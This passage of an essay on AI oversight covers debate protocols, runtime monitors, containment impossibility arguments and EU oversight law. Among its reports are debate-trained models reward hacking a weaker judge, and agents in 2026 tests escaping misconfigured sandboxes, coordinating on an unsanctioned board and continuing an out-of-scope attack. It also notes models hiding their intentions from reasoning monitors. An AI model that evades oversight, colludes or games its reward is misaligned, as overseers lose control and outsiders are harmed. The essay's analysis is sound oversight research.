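A prover who claimed a total of 4 would have to send something other than 3a in the first step, such as 4a. Two different expressions of this kind are straight lines when graphed and cross at most once, so the false expression almost certainly gives a wrong number at a random value of a. The prover then has to defend that number with another false expression, and the direct calculation at the end shows that the claim is false. If the verifier chooses from 2^61 numbers, the prover's chance of escaping detection is about three in 2^61. In practice, both sides keep only the remainder after division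 by a large prime, so that the numbers stay short. With 100 inputs, 100 such rounds replace counting over 2^100 combinations.

Sum-check is the main tool in the proof of the theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier whenever the answer is yes, but almost never when it is no. Shamir proved that these are exactly the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include predicting the machines in Huneman's example, whose central control compares the numbers of machines in particular states. But the theorem places no limit on the prover's computing power, and an honest prover may need exponential time.

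Delegation protocols avoid this by keeping the prover's work close to that of the original computation. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed one for computations made of layers of simple gates. For rule 110, the layers correspond to rows. The prover makes a claim about the last row, and sum-check turns it into a claim about a random combination of the cells in the row above. This repeats up to the starting row, which the verifier knows. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the verifier's time grows with the length of the input plus the number of layers, apart from logarithmic factors, and the prover's time is polynomial in the number of gates. For many kinds of circuit, later versions reduce the prover's extra work to a modest multiple of the original computation.

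For the run of rule 110, the verifier's work is then roughly proportional to the number of rows, a million, instead of the number of cells, half a trillion. The verifier must still do some work for every row, so the serial depth of a computation limits how much this method can reduce the work, just as it limits how much parallel processors can help.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes another protocol, in which the verifier's time depends on the computation's memory instead of its depth. That time is proportional to the square of the memory, apart from logarithmic factors. For the million-step run, this saves nothing, because the square of a million cells is a trillion. But if rule 110 ran for a billion steps on a ring of 1,000 cells, the verifier would need about a million operations, times those factors, instead of a trillion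 cell updates.

Cryptographers can reduce the verifier's work further. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how a prover can encode a record so that any mistake affects a large part of it, commit to the encoding with a hash tree, and reveal only the few places the verifier asks about. Random checks are then likely to catch a mistake, provided the prover cannot break the hash function. However, producing the proof takes the prover much more work. *Verde* cites 2024 figures for a network with 125 million parameters, where proving a single forward pass took over a minute and proving one training step took about 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 10,000 forward passes would take about a week, though newer systems may be faster.

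Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that a company ran the stated network correctly on the stated input. The network's answer may still be false, or its action harmful.

### When the rule is a person's judgement

Sum-check needs a formula for the computation, and nobody has one for whether a contract clause is fair or a scientific study is well designed. Researchers therefore model human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it works. IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general when the computation can consult such an oracle.

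Suppose a contract is acceptable only if an expert would approve each of its 1,000 clauses. If a single prover claims that all of them are fine, the verifier has to ask the expert about every clause, because the expert's opinion of one reveals nothing about the others. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that formalizes this difficulty. But if a rival prover says that clause 612 is unacceptable, the expert only has to read that clause.

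In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using such rivals to oversee AI. In their method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who wins. They proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge working in polynomial time can settle every problem in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues point out that this result still holds when the computation consults an oracle.

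A debate about a long computation can proceed by repeated halving, as in Alice and Bob's dispute. One debater states what the state was halfway through, and the other chooses which half to challenge. They repeat this on the chosen half until only one step is left. A computation of 2^100 steps takes 100 rounds. But the honest debater has to know the state after 2^99 steps, which no real AI system could compute if the process had no shortcut.

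In doubly-efficient debate, introduced in 2023, the honest debater works in polynomial time and can still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the first debater writes out the whole computation, including every human judgement it relies on. The second debater points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and that the amount of human judgement needed does not depend on T. People provide this judgement during training. When the system is in use, the first debater's answer stands unless the second debater objects.

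People do not always agree in their judgements, so there is also a version of debate for uncertain judgements. In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and an AI system has to select reliable studies. The first debater predicts that 3/4 of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If the second debater objects, human raters examine the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 3/4.

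The number of ratings required is proportional to K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in people's judgements can affect the final answer. T can affect this number only through K. The protocol requires 192d² log 100 ratings of the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. Even if K is 1, this comes to about 20 million. A better analysis might lower the figure, but the current theorem requires an impractical amount of human work.

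The theorem also treats the raters as the standard of truth. If most people share a mistaken belief about statistics, the first debater wins by predicting the mistake. The theorem applies only to computations that a person could in principle check by reading the complete written record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful AI system may reach conclusions that have no such record of reasonable length.

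### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate would be more convenient if the debaters could break a claim into smaller claims only where they disagree, instead of having to write everything out. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem with this approach, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument that everyone knows is flawed but in which no one can find the flaw.

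Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but would have to factor x to know which. Choosing an interval at random and dividing it again doesn't help, because the same problem recurs at every level.

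The halving method worked for rule 110 because Alice and Bob each had a full record to compare. Nobody has carried out the astronomical number of divisions that the argument about x refers to, so there is no record to compare. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by requiring a written record, but that rules out many arguments that would be too long to write.

Prover-estimator debate deals with it by changing what the honest side has to do. The method first appeared in 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected an error in the main theorem. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a claim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until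 a person judges the last one.

If exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each a probability of 90%. Alice will probably choose a true claim, for which his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same trick at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of the error she exposes, so hiding the flaw from everyone, including herself, earns her very little.

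### Conclusions that survive small errors

An honest Alice can lose if Bob doubts each of her claims slightly. If her conclusion needs 100 claims to be true, Bob can give each a probability of 99%, and the probability that all of them are true may be as low as zero. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. For the 100-claim argument, ρ is 100.

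A majority vote can be much more stable. Suppose a statement counts as established if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 papers support the statement, one mistake overturns the majority and ρ is 50.

Stability protects honest arguments from rejection, but the method can resist false ones without it. Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice whose argument is unstable. Some correct arguments will lose, which may be acceptable to an overseer who is more worried about accepting a false claim than rejecting a true one.

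The guarantees are weak in other ways. The bound on Bob's computing time contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. With ten claims, this factor is about a billion. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels. If ρ is 4 and d is 10, that is about one four-millionth, while the human judge's final verdict can be worth up to 1. Such a small advantage may be undetectable in training.

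*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice also says which of her smaller claims are true, and Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise, he picks one of the claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each claim matters. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the statement, but most do not. At least 17 of her 66 claims are then false, so the probability that a random pick finds a false one is at least 17/66, or about 26%. The probability that ten independent picks all miss is at most about 5%.

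If each paper's reliability depends on further evidence, Bob has to make a lucky choice at every level. With ρ = 4 and five levels, his chance of success in one debate may be only one in 1,024, so he needs several thousand debates to be confident of success. If every claim depended on 99 others, going through all the evidence would take about 9.5 billion checks. The protocol's guarantee covers each individual question, unlike that of prover-estimator debate, which guarantees good results only on average.

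Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Finding a false claim then takes at least on the order of ρ^d queries. For these problems, going below that minimum would require knowing something about how people judge.

Similar assumptions can make the second debater unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) considers computations whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers and uses Kilian's method to prove that the result follows from them. The verifier then picks 2/ε questions at random and asks a person whether the listed answers are right. If a computation relies on 10,000 judgements and can tolerate 1% of them being wrong, the verifier checks 200. If more than 1% of the listed answers are wrong, the list passes this test with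 probability at most 13.5%, and repeating the test lowers that quickly.

This method would not work for the contract that needs all 1,000 clauses to be acceptable, because one wrong answer changes the result. Chen and colleagues have a different protocol that needs only one query and tolerates no errors, but it assumes that a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle. The verifier must be able to ask for the polynomial's value at any point, including points that don't correspond to a real question, and a person cannot answer a query like that. The methods also require an exact description of the task, even if the verifier is too weak to carry it out. Chen and colleagues say that handling tasks nobody knows how to specify is an open problem, and they have not yet tested their protocols in experiments.

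### How well judges do in practice

The theorems assume that debaters play well and judges answer small questions correctly, and experiments test what happens when these assumptions may not hold. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each of 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. In the basic debate condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Language models also served as judges, without such beliefs in the runs shown here.

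| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, voting with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant, but the changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were not. In a comparison condition called consultancy, where a single AI system argued for one answer, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. So debate helped people more than one-sided advice did. But an individual who is right 57.6% of the time, when guessing gives 50%, is not a reliable overseer. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Only about a quarter of debate participants were at least 85% confident afterwards, but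 75% of those were right.

Whether a model benefits from debate may depend on how it uses the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles, a second copy of it criticised the answers, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a judge gains little from criticism it doesn't check.

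Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts may also learn to deceive the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for longer with a critic, which matters more when there are no correct answers to show when to stop training.

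However, in early experiments the critic misled the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every debate whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. The theorems on debate do not cover this failure, because they assume that a judge's answer to a small question doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

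### Verified but not understood

A judge can settle a debate correctly while learning very little about its subject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. A second system claims one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one line, then to a library the line uses, and finally to which version of that library is installed. The judge can look up the version in a minute and decide who is right without reading most of the code.

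A verifier can confirm a result without gaining the understanding that Beisbart asks for. In the sum-check example, the verifier learns that three combinations lead to approval, but not why there are three. The judge in the dispute over rule 110 knows which party made a mistake, but would need another run and another check to say how a different starting row would change the last row. Someone who read the whole record would at least have seen every step, as a reader of a surveyable proof does.

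An overseer can also check an explanation. Finding the smallest change to an AI agent's instructions that would have stopped it from deleting a backup may take a huge number of runs. But if a prover claims that removing three particular instructions would have been enough, the overseer can check this with one run, if the agent behaves the same way each time. The overseer then knows something about why the agent deleted the backup. Verifying that removing fewer instructions would not have been enough is harder, because that claim covers every single instruction and every pair.

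## Whether unpredictable systems can be controlled

Someone who holds one cell of rule 30 at white controls everything beyond that cell without predicting the rest of the pattern. Several authors argue that people cannot control highly capable AI in this way. They start from theorems about what no general procedure can do, so they need a further premise to reach a conclusion about any particular system.

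### The containment proof

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a machine that far surpasses the best human minds and runs a program on a description of the state of the world. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy has to decide before the program runs. They prove that no such strategy exists by applying the argument for Rice's theorem to the property of harming people. The proof uses a program that runs a Turing machine in isolation and, if the Turing machine halts, performs a harmful action. A method that could always predict whether such programs will harm people would solve the halting problem.

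Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine and that the world can supply any input. Under these assumptions, no algorithm is right about even this one program for every input. This partly answers the objection that an overseer has to deal with one program, not all of them. But the overseer faces one input at a time, and the theorem does not identify any input for which the answer cannot be determined.

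The definition of containment also requires that the controller never block a harmless run. A more cautious controller could spend an hour looking for a proof that a run is harmless, and block the run if it found none. The theorem doesn't rule out this controller, which may be safe but might block nearly everything useful.

The program in the proof is easy to control. An overseer can let T run indefinitely and refuse the harmful action if the program ever requests it, without needing to know whether T halts. The overseer does have to recognise the harmful action, which is easy here because the proof treats it as a single named operation.

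Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove some programs safe, for instance in train scheduling, but they maintain that restricting programs and inputs "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence", because problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, they argue, require unrestricted programs that take the whole world as input. They give no proof for this step from the claim that no procedure works for all programs to the claim that none works for a superintelligence. They also concede that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that these will not start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

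One of the paper's own examples has since become a counterexample to the pessimistic reading. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size, but individual sizes can still be solved. In 2016 about 40 machines with five states had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state machines with a machine-checked proof, which confirmed that the longest run before halting takes 47,176,870 steps.

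### Orders and guarantees

Yampolskiy, who also argued that advanced AI must be unexplainable, makes a broader case against control. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control, using a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
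- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It drives the passenger to the gym because it has judged that a workout would be good for them.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. If someone orders an AI to disobey, it violates the order whether it obeys or not, so it cannot follow every order. This is true, but it would be equally true of a lift that could be given the same order, and it doesn't prevent a self-driving car from obeying every order to stop. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), lists the uncontrollability result as proved "under degenerate conditions".

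Yampolskiy regards delegated control as no control, and the two kinds in between as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He accepts that a compromise could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk, but he requires 100% certainty and considers partial safety insufficient when the survival of humanity is at stake. This argument is about how much risk is acceptable and does not depend on the paradox.

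He also applies Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can test every program for a property such as safety. He grants that designers could avoid the problem by building a particular AI to be safe, instead of testing an arbitrary one, but he doubts that they will. About 10,000 people attended a leading machine-learning conference and perhaps 100 attended its safety workshop, so he estimates that 1% of researchers work on safety. He calculates that even if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, they have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91% chance of "having to deal with an arbitrary AI".

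Conference attendance is a weak basis for such a figure. The argument also uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In Rice's theorem, it means that one method must work for every possible program, while in the estimate it means that the builders did not make safety a priority. Even a carelessly built system is one particular system, and someone may be able to prove things about it. The estimate does point to a real difficulty, because proofs are much harder to find for a system that nobody designed with them in mind.

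### From hard cases to actual systems

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about language models. It describes an AI agent that simulates a Turing machine internally. If the machine halts, the agent's outputs become constant, and if it doesn't, they keep changing. No general method can tell which will happen, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

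The paper then extends this conclusion to "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent based on a large language model. This doesn't follow, because the proof covers a family of agents constructed to depend on the halting problem, and an agent that sorts invoices may not belong to it. The proof also sets no limit on how long an agent runs. If the overseer stops every run after 10,000 steps, the halting problem no longer applies, although the agent may still do harm before then.

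Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relies mainly on results about how much computation verification takes. Alignment is the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. He argues that people disagree about this goal and that AI may change what they want, and that even a precise goal would come without general guarantees. Three of the results he cites concern the following tasks:

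| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Check whether a system satisfies a statement in temporal logic, such as "every request eventually gets an answer" | PSPACE-complete |
| Verify simple properties of a neural network that uses ReLU | NP-complete |
| Verify simple properties of an idealised transformer whose attention heads each read from one position | EXPSPACE-complete |

EXPSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in a power of the input's length. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time method, so the last result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

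Großmann says that these results concern the worst case and do not make every system hard to verify. The first row is an example, since engineers routinely check temporal-logic statements about computer chips and communication protocols. The time a check takes grows exponentially with the length of the statement, but most useful statements are short. For a fixed statement, the time grows only in proportion to the number of states the system can be in, though that number can be so large that the check is impossible in practice.

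Großmann defends using worst cases because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult situations. This is right for a guarantee that covers every system in every environment, but an overseer may need one for a single system and a few dangerous actions. Worst cases also matter more when an attacker is looking for them. He cites a 2026 proof by Sarah Ball and colleagues that language models can be built for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. An overseer of such a model couldn't rely on filtering prompts, but could still restrict which files the model can open.

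### Letting AI systems check one another

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that people should stop trying to force AI systems to be fully aligned and should encourage systems with different goals. These systems could oppose one another, and people could side with whichever was closest to their own interests. They argue that the probability of all the systems becoming harmful at once falls exponentially with the number of systems.

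Suppose there are five systems and each has a 10% chance of becoming harmful. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five become harmful is one in 100,000. But developers train language models on similar data with similar methods, so the models may share flaws. Even a 1% chance of a flaw that makes all five harmful raises the probability to at least one in 100, a thousand times higher. And if a single harmful system can do irreparable damage, adding systems increases the risk. Even with independent chances, the probability that at least one of the five is harmful is 41%, compared with 10% for one system.

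Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models discuss subjects such as euthanasia and the exploitation of nature, while a human participant or two deliberately subversive models tried to change the others' opinions. These experiments do not test whether one AI system can stop another. Commercial models mostly kept their positions. The open models expressed a wider range of views, with more than 12 clusters of similar comments at the peak, compared with five for the commercial models. The researchers interpret this variety as resilience. But two of the open models often agreed with the subversive ones, whereas a system of mutual checks would require them to resist.

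The impossibility argument doesn't support the proposal either. AI systems could still converge even if nobody can decide in general whether they will. Debate between AI systems has a firmer basis because it rewards one system for exposing another's mistakes, whether or not their goals conflict.

### Systems built from proved parts

A more direct reply to the impossibility theorems is to avoid arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether it is aligned. But they point out that engineers can start with components that provably have a certain property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

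An ordinary neural network with finitely many layers always halts, because each layer performs a fixed number of operations. If the input has L bits, one can in principle check the network's output on all 2ᴸ inputs, but this is infeasible in practice for L = 100. One proposed alternative is to add a judge function that approves or rejects each output based on the input and the output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. As long as the network and the judge always finish, the system returns only approved outputs or the default answer, however unpredictable the network is.

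A loop can remove the guarantee that a computation will stop. A language model keeps writing until it produces a token that marks the end, and it might never do so, so developers already impose a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly, so it also needs a limit on the number of calls. A judge that approves each output separately may miss harm that several outputs cause together.

Limits of this kind make questions about the system decidable, but not necessarily easy to answer. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit on the order of 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take a computer performing a billion steps per second about 38 million years. They say that a decidable system may still be misaligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

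A system can lack a property that each of its parts has. Suppose one component can read private files but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read files. Neither can leak a secret alone, but together they can. An engineer who wants to rule out leaks therefore has to prove something about how the components are connected. Großmann makes the same point about groups of AI agents, which may behave badly even if every member meets its own standard.

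### Control by feedback

A thermostat controls a room's temperature without predicting it. Suppose it turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor temperature T and the outdoor temperature Tₒ, and the heating can add 5 degrees per hour. With the heating on, the temperature changes at the rate

dT/dt = 5 − 0.1(T − Tₒ) degrees per hour.

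The thermostat measures the temperature and responds, without any information about tomorrow's weather or who will open a window. This keeps the room within its limits as long as the heating is strong enough, which in this example means at outdoor temperatures down to −31°C. The installer needs to know roughly how much heat the room can lose, but doesn't need to predict when it will lose it.

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot control a superintelligence because control requires a model of the system, and people cannot model a superintelligence. He cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem applies only to optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat that lets the temperature vary by two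 degrees is far from optimal but satisfies the people in the room.

Another of Ashby's results, the law of requisite variety, is that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. If a hundred faults each need a different repair, someone with only an off switch cannot make the repairs. But switching the system off may prevent all hundred faults from doing further damage, if the system is safe when off.

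Feedback can correct an error only after it has occurred. A thermostat turns on the heat only once the room is too cold, but a degree of cold does no lasting harm. This limitation matters more for AI, because the first detectable error may be the loss of a customer's only backup, and by then it is too late to correct.

Delay also makes control harder. If the thermostat receives each temperature reading an hour late and it is 0°C outside, the heating stays on for an hour after the room reaches 21°C, and the temperature climbs to almost 24°C. An overseer who reads a fast AI agent's logs a day late has a similar problem.

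### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can avoid the first of these problems by checking each action before it takes effect. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes exactly which rules can be enforced by watching a program run and stopping it. The monitor is a simple machine that changes state as the program acts.

A monitor can enforce the rule "send no messages after reading a private file" by storing only whether the agent has read one. It starts in a state that allows sending and moves to a second state when the agent reads a private file. If the agent then tries to send a message, the monitor stops the message from being sent. The monitor makes one quick check per action, so a run of 10,000 actions takes 10,000 checks even if the agent's computation has no shortcut.

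Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping a run are safety properties. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) defines a safety property as a rule where every run that breaks it contains a point after which no continuation could make the run acceptable. "Never do X" is a safety property because the first X breaks the rule permanently. A liveness property, such as "eventually make a backup", is a rule where any finite run could still be continued into an acceptable one. An agent that hasn't made a backup could still make one later, so a monitor can never detect a violation from the run so far. Stopping the agent before it makes a backup would guarantee that it breaks the rule.

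A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change the agent's actions. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes monitors that suppress actions or insert new ones, which lets them enforce some liveness properties (rules that something must eventually happen). For example, a monitor could hold back every deletion until the agent has stored a copy of the file, or insert the copying step itself. Such monitors may have to remember a great deal about the run, and some rules that are enforceable in theory would need too much memory in practice.

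The monitor must also be able to prevent the action. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "make no payments after 5 p.m." by refusing late payments, but it can't enforce "file the report by 5 p.m." by stopping the agent, because the deadline will still pass. If an agent finds a route to the internet that bypasses the monitor, the monitor can at best observe the agent's messages.

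These distinctions give different answers for rules that an overseer might want an AI agent to follow.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Never open a certain folder | Yes, by stopping the agent before it opens the folder |
| Send no messages after reading a private file | Yes, if it remembers whether the agent has read one |
| Delete no file until a copy exists | Yes, by refusing or delaying deletions |
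| Eventually make a backup | Not by stopping the agent |
| File the report by 5 p.m. | Not by stopping the agent |
| Do not let one customer's private data affect the reply to another | Not in general, because this depends on what the agent would have written if the data had been different |
| Never cause harm | Only where someone can specify harmful actions that the monitor can recognise in time |

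The second-to-last rule compares several possible runs, but a monitor observes only one. Fair treatment is hard to monitor for a similar reason, since the way a lender's system handles any one applicant may not show whether it treated two groups alike.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the last rule. Großmann cites their journal article as proof that nobody can decide "at runtime" whether an action will cause harm, but the theorem in the 2016 preprint is about judging a program and its input beforehand. A monitor doesn't have to solve that problem, but someone does have to translate "never cause harm" into rules about actions, which requires predicting which kinds of action could be harmful. If the rules are too narrow, the monitor will miss some harm, and if they are too broad, it will block useful work. Similarly, a 2026 paper that Großmann cites argues that when attackers hide instructions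 in the material an agent reads, fixed rules either let the attacks through or block legitimate requests.

### Fast and irreversible actions

A monitor that reviews actions after they happen can limit further damage, but it can't prevent the first harmful step. If an agent takes 20 actions per second and a person needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and press a stop button, the agent will take 600 more actions before it stops. This may not matter if the agent is editing a draft, but it may matter very much if it is sending payments.

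Checking every action in advance would make most agents too slow to be useful. If a person spends one minute on each of 10,000 actions, the review takes almost seven days without a break. But if only 50 of the actions are irreversible, a person can check those in 50 minutes and leave the rest to automatic rules. This depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, but the agent may have deleted the backup earlier.

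An overseer can also make actions reversible. A programming agent can work on a copy of a company's files, and a person can examine the changes before applying them to the originals. The agent can take any number of unpredictable steps on the copy without affecting the originals. This is harder when the agent needs a response from the outside world. If it has to email a supplier and wait for the answer, someone must allow the email to be sent, and that can't be undone.

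Actions that look harmless individually may also cause harm together. An agent might read a password, convert it into a different format and include it in a routine report. A monitor that checks each action on its own could approve all three. In July 2026, OpenAI described a limited deployment in which it monitored sequences of actions. A limited deployment also reduces the damage if the monitor misses something.

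Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. A car that brakes in the middle of a motorway because its passenger told it to stop may cause a crash. Interrupting an agent while it is moving a database may leave some of the data in neither place. The overseer of such a system needs to know in advance at least one safe way to stop it from any point in the run, even without knowing which point it will have reached.

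Großmann cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know about it, and that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to conceal its intentions. A rule such as "never open this folder" is less vulnerable, because an agent that conceals its intention would still have to get around the monitor to open the folder.

### Finding out by running

Running rule 30 to find out what it does is harmless, because the cells have no effect on anything else. When an AI agent has access to email, bank accounts or other people's computers, running it to see whether it will do damage may cause the damage.

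Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a test for harm must not itself harm anyone, so it has to simulate the program in isolation. Developers similarly test agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to have no effect on the outside. But a sandbox cannot include the whole world, so the agent receives different inputs there than it will in use. Giving the agent access to real websites makes the test more realistic but weakens the isolation. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

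The isolation can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Großmann, agents recognised that the attack was unintended but kept participating. One wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

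These incidents show that a test can harm outsiders when the barrier around it is weaker than its designers believed. They also give reason to doubt that several AI agents will restrain one another, at least when the agents are similar and work on the same task. They do not demonstrate that the agents were irreducible.

That agent's message also suggests that an overseer doesn't always have to predict an attack to stop it. A monitor that read the text in time could have paused the run. A rule that blocked connections to outside systems would have worked even if no one had read the text, provided the agents could not get around the rule. Either safeguard would have had to be in place before the run began.

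### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include many systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseers to:

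- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

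These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to watch for unexpected performance, which implies that some will occur. It does not require anyone to predict individual outputs. Other parts of the Act require providers to identify foreseeable risks and test their systems, which involves predicting kinds of harm. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Because this check comes before the action, it does not depend on someone pressing a stop button in time.

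The EU's data protection law deals with decisions that have already been made. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from her personal data.

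The Court also held that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A complete record of a computation would therefore fail the Court's test, even though it includes every cause. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

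A lender can change the applicant's income in the data, run the system again and report whether the decision changes. If one run takes a second, this is easy even without a shortcut, and nobody has to predict the output. The related problem of finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision is NP-complete for neural networks, but the Court did not ask for the smallest change.
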